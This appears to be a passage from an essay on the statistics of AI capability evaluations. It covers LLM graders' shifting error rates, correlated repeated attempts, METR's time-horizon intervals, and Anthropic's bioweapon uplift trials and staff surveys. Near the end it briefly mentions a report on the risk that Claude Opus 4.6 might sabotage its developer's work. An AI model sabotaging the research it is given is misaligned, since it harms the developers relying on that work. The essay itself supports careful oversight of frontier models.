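If the developer knew t and f exactly, the plug-in cut-off of 8.3% would be correct, and a model with a true rate of 4% would clear about 85% of the time. With 200 human labels and the corrected cut-off, the same model clears about 12% of the time. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the oracle gap. They prove that, as the number of graded outputs grows, a developer who knows the grader's error rates will eventually clear every model below the threshold, while one who has to estimate them will not.

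The paper's simulations used a tolerated failure rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 graded outputs, repeated 1,000 times. The corrected rule kept false clearances below 5%, even when the grader flagged most of the acceptable outputs. Its power depended heavily on the grader. By the formulas in the paper, a model with a true failure rate of 15% clears about 99% of the time if the grader has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If the false-positive rate is 50%, that falls to about 27%. A test that used only the 100 human labels would clear the same model about 79% of the time.

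Experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers showed the same pattern. None of this work tested the corrected rule at a tolerated rate of 5% or lower with only a few positives.

Prior knowledge can narrow the gap. For example, a developer that is sure the grader catches at least 80% of positives can rule out lower estimates. Feng and colleagues found that such bounds helped most with fewer than 50 human labels. But if the grader's true catch rate lies outside the bounds, the rate of false clearances can again exceed its nominal level.

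### Human labels alone may be better

In the worked example, the developer would do better without the grader. Suppose the experts label 200 random outputs from the new model instead of 200 from earlier models. An exact test clears the new model if at most four are positive. A model with a true rate of 1% then passes about 95% of the time, compared with 58% using the grader and the corrected cut-off.

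Feng and colleagues derive a condition for the grader to be worth using. With many graded outputs, it gives more power than the same number of human labels when

(t − f)² > [ p₀² t(1 − t)/p + (1 − p₀)² f(1 − f)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ].

For a model with a true rate near 5%, the left side in the example is 0.56 and the right side is 1.12. A grader that catches 80% of positives would need a false-positive rate below about 2% to be worthwhile. If the tolerated rate were 1%, that rate would need to be below about 0.5%. When positives are rare, even a small false-positive rate produces more false flags than true ones.

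Real graders often fail this kind of test. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven graders beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, although one did on AlpacaEval, another set of answer comparisons. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. The grader would reduce the number of human labels needed in only six of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

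A grader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would take four times as many human labels as having people check the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. The best pair was GPT-5.5 grading the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which would cut the number of labels by about 30%. Even this reduction is optimistic, because Choi and colleagues leave out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate on.

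A grader is easier to justify if the developer can calibrate it once and reuse it. A grader with stable error rates could assess dozens of models with no new labels, whereas human labels on one model's outputs don't directly measure the next model's behavior.

### A new model can change the grader's error rates

Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the new model has a different share of positives from the calibration sample. This is useful for dangerous capabilities, where positives are scarce, because a developer can deliberately add extra positives to the calibration sample. But the correction requires t and f to stay the same.

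If they change, the estimated true rate is wrong on average by

[ p × (change in t) + (1 − p) × (change in f) ] / (t − f),

where t and f in the denominator are the old rates. Fiedler and Ameur's group each derive a version of this formula, in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027). The division by t − f makes the same change more harmful when the grader was poor to begin with.

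If the new model in the example writes more clearly than the earlier ones, the grader's false-positive rate on it might be 2% instead of 5%. The grader would then be more accurate, but the developer would still be subtracting false positives at the old 5% rate. A model exactly at the threshold would have a graded rate of 5.9% and clear the corrected cut-off about 54% of the time. If instead the new model's dangerous outputs are harder to recognise and t falls from 80% to 50%, the false-clearance rate is about 23%.

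More human labels from the earlier models make this worse, because they narrow the margin without accounting for the later change in the grader's behaviour. With 2,000 labels, the false-clearance rates rise to over 99% and about 83%.

Fiedler found large changes of this kind between two ordinary models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the grader Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 77%, but the correction based on Qwen's answers estimated it at 24%. In a test for a dangerous capability, an error like that would lead evaluators to clear a very capable model.

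It also reversed the comparison between the two. Gemma was about 5 points better, but the corrected estimate put it 33 points worse (95% interval: 19 to 49 points worse). Calibrating the grader separately on each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better, because the grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

Fiedler recommends reporting t − f (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) for each model, along with the difference between models. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one does not rule out a problem. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 9 points when the two models were practically tied.

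AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, may be especially hard to grade consistently. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents in which three graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest attempts but only 18% to 48% among the longest. The length of an attempt may not have caused the drop, but if it did, an agent that succeeds by persisting longer could look less capable than it is.

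In their own experiment, they simulated four agents whose attempts differed in ways that affected the grader. They gave the correction the grader's exact average error rates on the calibration attempts, so limited calibration data could not have caused the errors. The correction was still wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points. Its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs. Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings doesn't reliably help, because if the grader is usually wrong about some kind of attempt, the vote is wrong about it even more often.

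### Checking a random sample of the new model's outputs

Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of the new model's outputs. The developer predicts every output's human label from the grader's verdict. For each sampled output, it adds a correction to the prediction, equal to the human label minus the prediction, divided by the probability of sampling that output. The average over all outputs is correct in expectation even if the grader is poor, because the human labels correct its mistakes on this model. In the four-agent simulation, this method reduced the largest bias to below 0.3 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

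The method also makes better use of the 200 human labels in the worked example. At a true rate of 5%, calibrating the grader on earlier models gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Using human labels alone gives 1.5 points, and combining labels from a random sample with the grader's verdicts gives about 1.3. If the developer samples flagged outputs about five times as often as unflagged ones, the standard error falls to about 1 point.

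That last figure depends on very few observations. Experts would read only about 140 of the more than 9,000 unflagged outputs, and each dangerous output they found would raise the estimated true rate by about 0.7 percentage points. With a tolerated rate of 5%, finding two more or two fewer could easily change the decision.

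## Few tasks and many attempts

A developer can wrongly clear a model even when every attempt is graded correctly. Suppose the developer considers a model dangerous if it would succeed in at least half of its attempts to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Nobody can test every procedure, so the developer writes eight troubleshooting tasks and has the model attempt each one 10 times. Experts grade all 80 attempts correctly.

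If the attempts were independent, the score of a model exactly at the threshold would have a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, and a cut-off of 40.8% would keep false clearances to 5%. But attempts at the same task are correlated. A model will probably diagnose a particular failed reaction correctly nearly every time if it has learned why that reaction fails, and keep getting it wrong otherwise. From later attempts, the developer mostly learns more about that one task, while the capability threshold concerns thousands of untested procedures.

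### Eighty attempts worth about 22

The intra-task correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same task, drawn at random from the wider class. It is 0 if the model is equally likely to pass every task, and 1 if the model either always passes or always fails each task.

With m attempts at each task, the variance of the score is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor of

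1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect for 10 attempts per task is 3.7, so the 80 attempts are worth about 22 independent ones and the true standard error is 10.8 points.

| Design, with ρ = 0.3 | Effective sample size | Standard error | False clearances if the developer counts every attempt as independent |
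|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 1 attempt each | 80 | 5.6 points | 5% |
| 40 tasks, 2 attempts each | 62 | 6.4 | 7% |
| 16 tasks, 5 attempts each | 36 | 8.3 | 13% |
| 8 tasks, 10 attempts each | 22 | 10.8 | 20% |
| 8 tasks, 100 attempts each | 26 | 9.8 | 38% |

Running 10 times as many attempts on the same eight tasks barely improves the score's precision, and the effective sample size can never exceed 8/0.3, or about 27. But the extra attempts make the developer's calculated margin much smaller, so the false-clearance rate nearly doubles.

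Repeated attempts can be worthwhile because a good task is expensive to write. For a fixed budget, the best number of attempts per task is the square root of (C/c)(1 − ρ)/ρ, where C is the cost of a new task and c is the cost of one attempt. If a task costs 50 times as much as an attempt and ρ = 0.3, the best number is about 11. The developer's design may therefore be sensible, as long as nobody treats it as 80 independent trials.

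### Adding a layer for the tasks

A hierarchical model describes the evaluation at two levels. At the lower level, the model under test has a success rate p_j on task j, and its number of successes in 10 attempts follows a binomial distribution with that rate. At the upper level, the tasks are a sample from a population whose success rates have mean p and variance τ². The capability threshold applies to the mean success rate p.

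The between-task variance τ² is a hyperparameter because it governs the spread of the p_j rather than any single attempt. The correlation is ρ = τ²/[p(1 − p)]. For a model at the 50% threshold, ρ = 0.3 means success rates on different tasks have a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, nearly as much as if they were spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

With k tasks and m attempts at each, the variance of the score is

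τ²/k + [p(1 − p) − τ²]/(km).

Only the second term shrinks when the developer adds attempts. The first depends on the number of tasks.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, shows what happens when an analysis has no layer for differences between domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all 8,025 answers gives an overall score of 78%, which is close to the reasoning score mostly because there were more reasoning questions, and a standard error of only half a point. The paper's hierarchical model puts the overall score midway between the two domains, with an interval that stretches across both, because two domains are a very small sample for a claim about general skill.

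### Ignoring, fixing or averaging over the spread

The developer with eight tasks can treat the between-task variance in three ways. One is to ignore it, which means setting τ² to zero and gives the cut-off of 40.8%. The actual false-clearance rate is then 20%, which matches the earlier inflation formula with r = 2.7 (the design effect minus one).

The developer can instead calculate the success rate on each task, then divide the standard deviation of those eight rates by √8 to get a standard error that includes both sources of variation. If the developer treats this standard error as exact and subtracts 1.645 times its value from 50%, the false-clearance rate is about 7%.

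However, eight rates give only a rough estimate of their spread. A Bayesian analyst who starts with almost no knowledge of the spread averages over its posterior distribution. This replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, just as the chart based on 20 bottles led to one with 19. The developer then subtracts 1.895 standard errors, which restores the 5% if the task rates are normally distributed.

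| Treatment of the between-task variance | Typical cut-off, nominal 5% | Actual rate, nominal 5% | Nominal 1% | Nominal 0.135% | Clears a model with a true rate of 35%, nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 40.8% | 20% | 11% | 5.9% | 71% |
| Estimate it and fix it | 32.3% | 7% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 46% |
| Average over its posterior | 29.6% | 5% | 1% | 0.135% | 37% |

At a nominal 5%, leaving out the task layer here adds 15 percentage points to the false-clearance rate, while fixing the layer's hyperparameter, the spread, at its estimate adds two. The error from fixing the spread grows with stricter rules and with fewer tasks. The false-clearance rate is then about 10% with four tasks and about 17% with two.

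The margin can be too narrow even with the t quantile. If the capability threshold were 20% and ρ still 0.3, a model at the threshold would fail all 10 attempts at about 40% of tasks and do well on a few others. A sample that happened to miss those few easy tasks would have both a low average score and a small spread, so the developer would calculate too small a margin. The false-clearance rate would then be around 10%.

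### How alike are attempts at the same task?

A ρ of 0.3 may be too low for AI agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if the agent had even odds on every task in the mixed group, ρ would be about two thirds. With only six runs per task, some of the "always" tasks probably have success rates a little below 100%, which would lower ρ somewhat. At ρ = 2/3, the 80 attempts in the example are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and ignoring the task layer gives a false-clearance rate of 27%.

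Luettgau and colleagues saw a similar pattern on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. They ran each model 10 times per task, and on most tasks a model either passed every time or failed every time.

An evaluator can't tell from the average score how correlated repeated attempts at the same question are. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) compares word problems about simple tables with questions about whether arguments are logically valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on each set. On the table questions, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, and their success varied more between questions. An evaluator therefore learns less from repeating the table questions.

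Tasks can also resemble one another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. An ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

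The correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74. Based on the design effect, the standard deviation should have risen 2.8-fold, but it rose 3.5-fold. Most of the discrepancy arose because the comparison set's 100 templates were a large share of those available, so its score varied less than it would have with an unlimited supply.

The 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software repositories, and the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Even so, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

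Statisticians often handle clustering by resampling whole groups, but this is unreliable with few groups. Qiu's 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Qiu got better results by taking ρ from earlier evaluations and widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of the resulting design effect. Between 93% and 98% of these widened intervals contained the true score.

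This makes ρ a calibration parameter carried over from other models, and like a grader's error rates, it can change with a new model. Across most of the 129 systems Qiu examined on SWE-bench, the correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, which gives a design effect between 1.1 and 2.4 for 20 tasks from one repository. The correction was also less reliable when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which may be the more relevant score for a developer worried about persistent attackers. With 10 templates, only 76% of the widened intervals for that score contained the true value.

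### With eight tasks, the prior matters

Suppose the capability threshold is 20% and the model fails all 80 attempts across eight tasks. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 3.7% on its true success rate. Kaur's calculations for results with no successes also assume approximately independent trials. If ρ = 0.3 and success rates follow a beta distribution, the bound is about 8%. If the model either always passes or always fails each task, the developer effectively has only eight trials, and the bound rises to 31%, so even a result with no successes can't show that the model is below the threshold.

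The results can't show which of these bounds is right, because all eight tasks had zero successes and there is no observed variation between them. The t quantile doesn't help, because it multiplies an estimated standard error of zero. A Bayesian analysis still gives an answer, but one that depends heavily on the prior for the between-task variance. In this example, the developer can clear the model only if ρ is below about 0.77.

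Published priors differ on how large the correlation is likely to be. Luettgau and colleagues measure differences between tasks in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Their prior for the standard deviation between tasks is half-normal, the positive half of a bell curve, with a scale of 0.5. For a model with an average success rate of 50%, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.55 in log-odds, and the prior gives a larger value a probability of only about 0.2%.

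Bowyer and colleagues use a beta distribution for the success rates on different tasks. Their prior gives a probability of about 90% that ρ exceeds 0.3. With this prior, the clean result would be much less reassuring.

The comparison is a little unfair to Luettgau and colleagues, because their preferred model for GAIA adds a second source of variation between tasks. That source alone gives about a 20% probability of a correlation above 0.3. GAIA also has enough tasks for the data to outweigh either prior. If the developer used only the half-normal prior on the eight laboratory tasks, the prior would lower the estimated spread from about 1.55 to roughly 1.0. Even with the task layer included, the resulting interval would be about a quarter too narrow, which by a rough calculation puts the false-clearance rate above 10%.

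Bowyer and colleagues tested their approach on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions, grouped into tasks. Only the Bayesian method with a task layer produced intervals that contained the true value as often as intended at every size. Intervals from standard errors adjusted for clustering contained it too rarely in the small evaluations. These results are good evidence against normal approximations, but weaker evidence for the prior that the Bayesian method used. The simulation drew its success rates and correlations from that same prior, and Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average when their prior is correct. In further tests with data that didn't match the priors, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on normal approximations.

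A clearance rule also needs the right error rate for a model at the capability threshold, and getting the average error rate right over all possible success rates doesn't guarantee that. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from a prior before using it, to check whether the data look plausible. For the eight laboratory tasks, the developer could simulate models at the threshold, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.8, and count how often the rule clears them.

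### When the task list is the target

Sometimes the claim is only about the tasks on the list. NIST calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". For benchmark accuracy, the choice of tasks adds no error, because repeating the evaluation would use the same tasks.

In the example, a model that would succeed in exactly half of all attempts at those eight tasks has a score with a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with 10.8 points for the wider class. For those eight tasks alone, treating the 80 attempts as independent is slightly too cautious and gives a false-clearance rate of about 2.5% instead of 5%. NIST found the same thing when it compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual interval, based on the spread of scores across questions, was valid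 for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models had clearly different benchmark accuracies, while the difference in their generalized accuracy could have been due to chance.

A fixed list is a reasonable target if the developer wants to know whether an update has changed a model's performance on the same tasks. It may also be reasonable if the danger consists of eight known steps and there is a task for each. But a threshold defined as the ability to help novices make a weapon covers far more than eight tasks, and a precise score on the list doesn't make the developer's knowledge of that ability equally precise. (The list may also be a poor guide to real use, which no standard error can show.)

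In an intermediate case, only 20 suitable tasks exist and the developer picks eight of them at random. The between-task part of the variance then shrinks by 8/20, and the standard error is 8.8 points.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure of AI progress shows how much the choice of tasks can matter even in a large evaluation. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting the curve

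chance of success = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β],

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. Each model attempts each task roughly eight times. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples the families, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The interval therefore accounts for uncertainty from the choice of both tasks and families.

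The resulting intervals are very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives two main reasons: the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the model was already solving most of the suite. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted a similar warning from David Rein, also of METR, who insisted that METR meant it when it called the result very noisy.

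Suppose a developer had set a capability threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week. A rule based only on the estimate of 12 hours would have cleared the model, but a rule that required the upper end of the interval to be below 40 hours would not have. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because so few tasks were hard enough to show where the model's ability ended.

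A few tasks can change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose details are public, about 15% of the suite, its time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic, the model's developer, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

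METR considers the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its estimates, often a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% time horizons by up to 35%, which generally leaves them inside the intervals. In one of these fits, METR let success rates differ between tasks of the same length but fixed the correlation at 0.1. That is far below the two thirds suggested by GPT-5's results, so this fit probably still gives repeated attempts too much weight.

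The published intervals come from a plug-in calculation that treats the human time for each task as exact, although METR estimates that a single expert's time can easily be off by a factor of two or three. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the time horizons, and the intervals widened by only 14%. As with the eight laboratory tasks, the small number of tasks contributes much more uncertainty than the error in the parameter treated as exact. However, the 14% covers only random errors in the human times. If the times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual experts differ from one another, every time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

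The relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI is also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer who sets a guard band as a fixed multiple of the time horizon would get more protection in some ranges than in others.

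Even METR's wide intervals may be too narrow for the strongest models. Only the task families with long tasks provide much information about a time horizon of 12 hours or more, and Qiu's experiments show that resampling works poorly with few groups. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours with that suite are unreliable. More attempts at the same tasks would not have fixed this. METR's November update, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), instead adds tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

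## What developers' capability thresholds rest on

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was very wide even with about 230 tasks. Decisions about biological weapons often depend on much smaller samples, because developers want to measure how much a model helps people. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model, a control group attempts it without, and the developer compares their scores. Anthropic describes several of these trials in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Most of the groups had about 10 people.

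According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, reaching the threshold on one evaluation does not automatically mean that a model has the dangerous capability. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, decide whether it does after considering all the evidence. An error rate calculated for one evaluation therefore describes the strength of that evaluation's evidence, not how often the whole process clears a dangerous model.

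### A line at 2.8 times the control group's score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic divided each assisted group's average score by the control group's to get the uplift. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

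The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13% and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. This gave an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the company's stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, but that Opus 4 was too close to the threshold to rule out the need for them.

The 2.8 is a fixed number, but the score that counts as dangerous is not. With the control group at 25%, an assisted group reaches the line at 70%. If the control group had happened to score 20%, the line would have been at 56% and the Opus 4 group would have been above it. (The upper line was out of reach altogether, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would give an uplift of only 4.)

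Let M and C be the average scores with and without the model, and s_M and s_C their standard errors. As before, the variance of the difference M − C between independent groups is s_M² + s_C². For the ratio R = M/C, it is easier to work with the logarithm, whose variance is approximately

(s_M/M)² + (s_C/C)².

Suppose the ± figures are standard deviations among participants and each group had nine people. Both standard errors are then 4.3 percentage points. The Opus 4 group scored 38 points higher than the control group, with a 95% interval from 26 to 50, so the model almost certainly helped. But the 95% interval for the ratio of the two scores runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which extends well to either side of the 2.8 threshold. About 86% of the variance in the ratio's logarithm comes from the control group, because an error of 4.3 points is a much larger fraction of the control group's 25%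 than of the Opus 4 group's 63%.

The ± could also mean a 95% interval or a standard error, which would make the result less precise.

| Meaning of the ± | 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift | One-sided 95% upper limit, Opus 4 | One-sided 95% upper limit, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among nine people | 1.8 to 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 95% interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.77 |
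| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

These intervals are normal approximations, which are rough for groups this small. Student's t would widen the first to about 1.7 to 3.8. A rule requiring an upper limit below 2.8 would not have cleared Opus 4 on any of the three readings, and Anthropic reached the same answer by judgement. Sonnet 4 would have passed easily on the first reading and barely on the second, but failed on the third.

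A ratio line is particularly sensitive to calibration error because multiplying the control score by 2.8 also multiplies its error by 2.8. If the two groups are equally large and equally variable, the r in the earlier inflation formula is therefore 2.8², or about 7.8. A developer who aimed for a 5% false-clearance rate but allowed only for chance in the assisted group would clear a model exactly at the line about 29% of the time. Each group would have needed about 80 people for an observed uplift of 2.53 to be convincingly below 2.8, on the first reading of the ±.

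### Near misses and a moved line

For later models, Anthropic was mostly deciding whether they needed the next level of safeguards, ASL-4. In its virology trial, people with PhD-level training write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders check the protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably make it unworkable.

| Model assessed | Line for concern | People (control, assisted) | Result |
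|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Uplift above 2, or fewer than 4.5 failures on average | 11, 10 | Uplift 1.97, 5.8 failures |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Fewer than 1.8 failures | 6, 10 | 6.6 failures |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fewer than 1.8 failures | 6, 12 | 4.3 failures |

Anthropic registered its uplift thresholds for Opus 4.5 in advance, and its *System Card* (2025) for that model compares the measured uplift of 1.97 directly with the threshold of 2. If individual scores varied by 13 points, as they may have in the Opus 4 trial, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.5. A result of 1.97 would then be almost no evidence about whether the true uplift is above or below 2.

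The control group also did better than in the previous round, scoring about 34%, up from about 27%, judging by the published ratios. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. Dividing the Opus 4.5 group's score by the earlier control score would have given an uplift of 2.4, above the threshold of 2. Anthropic was right to use the matching control group, since extra time helps everyone. But uplift then depends on working time as well as on the model, so a threshold of 2 may not represent the same danger in both trials.

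Anthropic also published two different scores for the Opus 4.5 group, 0.668 in November and 0.61 in February. With the same control score, the lower score would reduce the uplift from 1.97 to about 1.8. Whatever the reason for the change, that reduction is several times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.5 had not reached the higher level, but acknowledged that the evidence was less clear than it would have liked.

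The Opus 4.6 group did worse than the Opus 4.5 group, averaging 6.6 failures compared with 5.6 in the updated figures, even though Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model so far. The Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four. With only 10 people in each group, chance could also explain much of the difference.

Anthropic had regarded an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of growing capability. In the same round, after further analysis and consultation with experts, it lowered this cutoff to 1.8, which it considered more representative of the problems people face when they take a complex protocol into a laboratory. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose 6.6 failures were above both cutoffs. Two months later, Anthropic reported an average of 4.3 for Claude Mythos Preview, which was below the old cutoff but above the new one.

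Sampling error can't explain why Mythos Preview missed the new line. Even the best of its 12 protocols had two critical failures, and if half of all such users could do better, the chance that none of 12 would is about one in 4,000. The result against the old line is much less certain, since 4.3 is at most about one standard error below 4.5. The outcome therefore depended mainly on where Anthropic put the line. Using the old line might not have changed the decision, though, because by then Anthropic treated the virology trial as evidence about known biological weapons and was already applying safeguards against those.

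### Trials that look for a success

Some trials have no numerical threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could raise 20 molecular biologists with PhDs to the level of world-class experts. The result would count as a warning only if the assisted and control groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The assisted group scored about twice as high as the control group, but experts did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

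Requiring a significant difference means that the model is presumed not to be dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise. If the 20 people were split into two groups of 10 and the model raised scores by a full standard deviation, an ordinary 5% test would detect the increase only about 56% of the time. Here the result would have fallen short of a warning anyway because no plan succeeded, so the weak test probably mattered little.

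For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave 10 biologists up to 16 hours to construct a catastrophic scenario. None produced a plan that was executable, substantially improved by the model, and distinguishable from earlier models' results. One such plan would have demonstrated a notable capability. But even if one in 10 such users could succeed, a group of 10 would contain no successes about 35% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%, the same as for a model that fails 10 independent trials.

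### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic's policy also had a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests Anthropic used to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6, given three months of improvements to its tools and setup, could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely", some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It found that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed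 the model met the threshold.

If the respondents were a random sample of staff, the original five out of 16 would put the 95% upper bound on the share who believed the threshold had been reached at about 55%. The zero out of 16 after the follow-up conversations would put it at about 17%. But both bounds describe the opinions of Anthropic's staff, and the threshold concerns what the model can do. If the staff share a mistaken impression of the model, surveying more of them would measure that impression more precisely but not correct it.

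In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR rated the small sample as a minor issue and was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the probability at 40%, they would have given the most reassuring answer available. METR recommended adding an option for probabilities below 1%, or letting people enter any number.

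METR also thought the survey's wording might encourage low estimates. The title included "ASL 4", and the main table asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but it learned that one of the five had never directly given the revised answer. METR was also sceptical, based on its own earlier experiments, that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

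METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied substantially on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The clearance may well have been correct, but the survey was not strong evidence for it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but METR published the review in May 2026 without redactions.

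Anthropic itself called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". For Opus 4.5, it had surveyed 18 of the model's heaviest users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate. It improved the sample for Opus 4.6 by deliberately including other staff. Anthropic also prepared a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

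### Expert baselines

A developer can also set a threshold by testing human experts, as in the earlier example with 100 expert attempts. For a set of virology questions with images, Anthropic uses the experts' average score of 22.1% as the threshold. Mythos Preview scored 57.4%. The experts' average would have to be too low by more than 35 points to put the model below the threshold, so sampling error hardly matters here.

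The error matters more on a test of analysing and designing RNA sequences, which 57 people recruited from the US labour market have also taken. Anthropic sets one cutoff at their 75th percentile and another at the best human score. With 57 people, the sample's 75th percentile has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points, so the lower cutoff could plausibly be anywhere from the 64th to the 86th percentile of the wider group of such specialists.

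The upper line depends on how many people take the test. The best of 57 randomly chosen specialists is, on average, at about the 98th percentile of the wider group, and the best of 200 is at about the 99.5th. If Anthropic tests more people, the line can rise but not fall, so a model becomes less likely to cross it.

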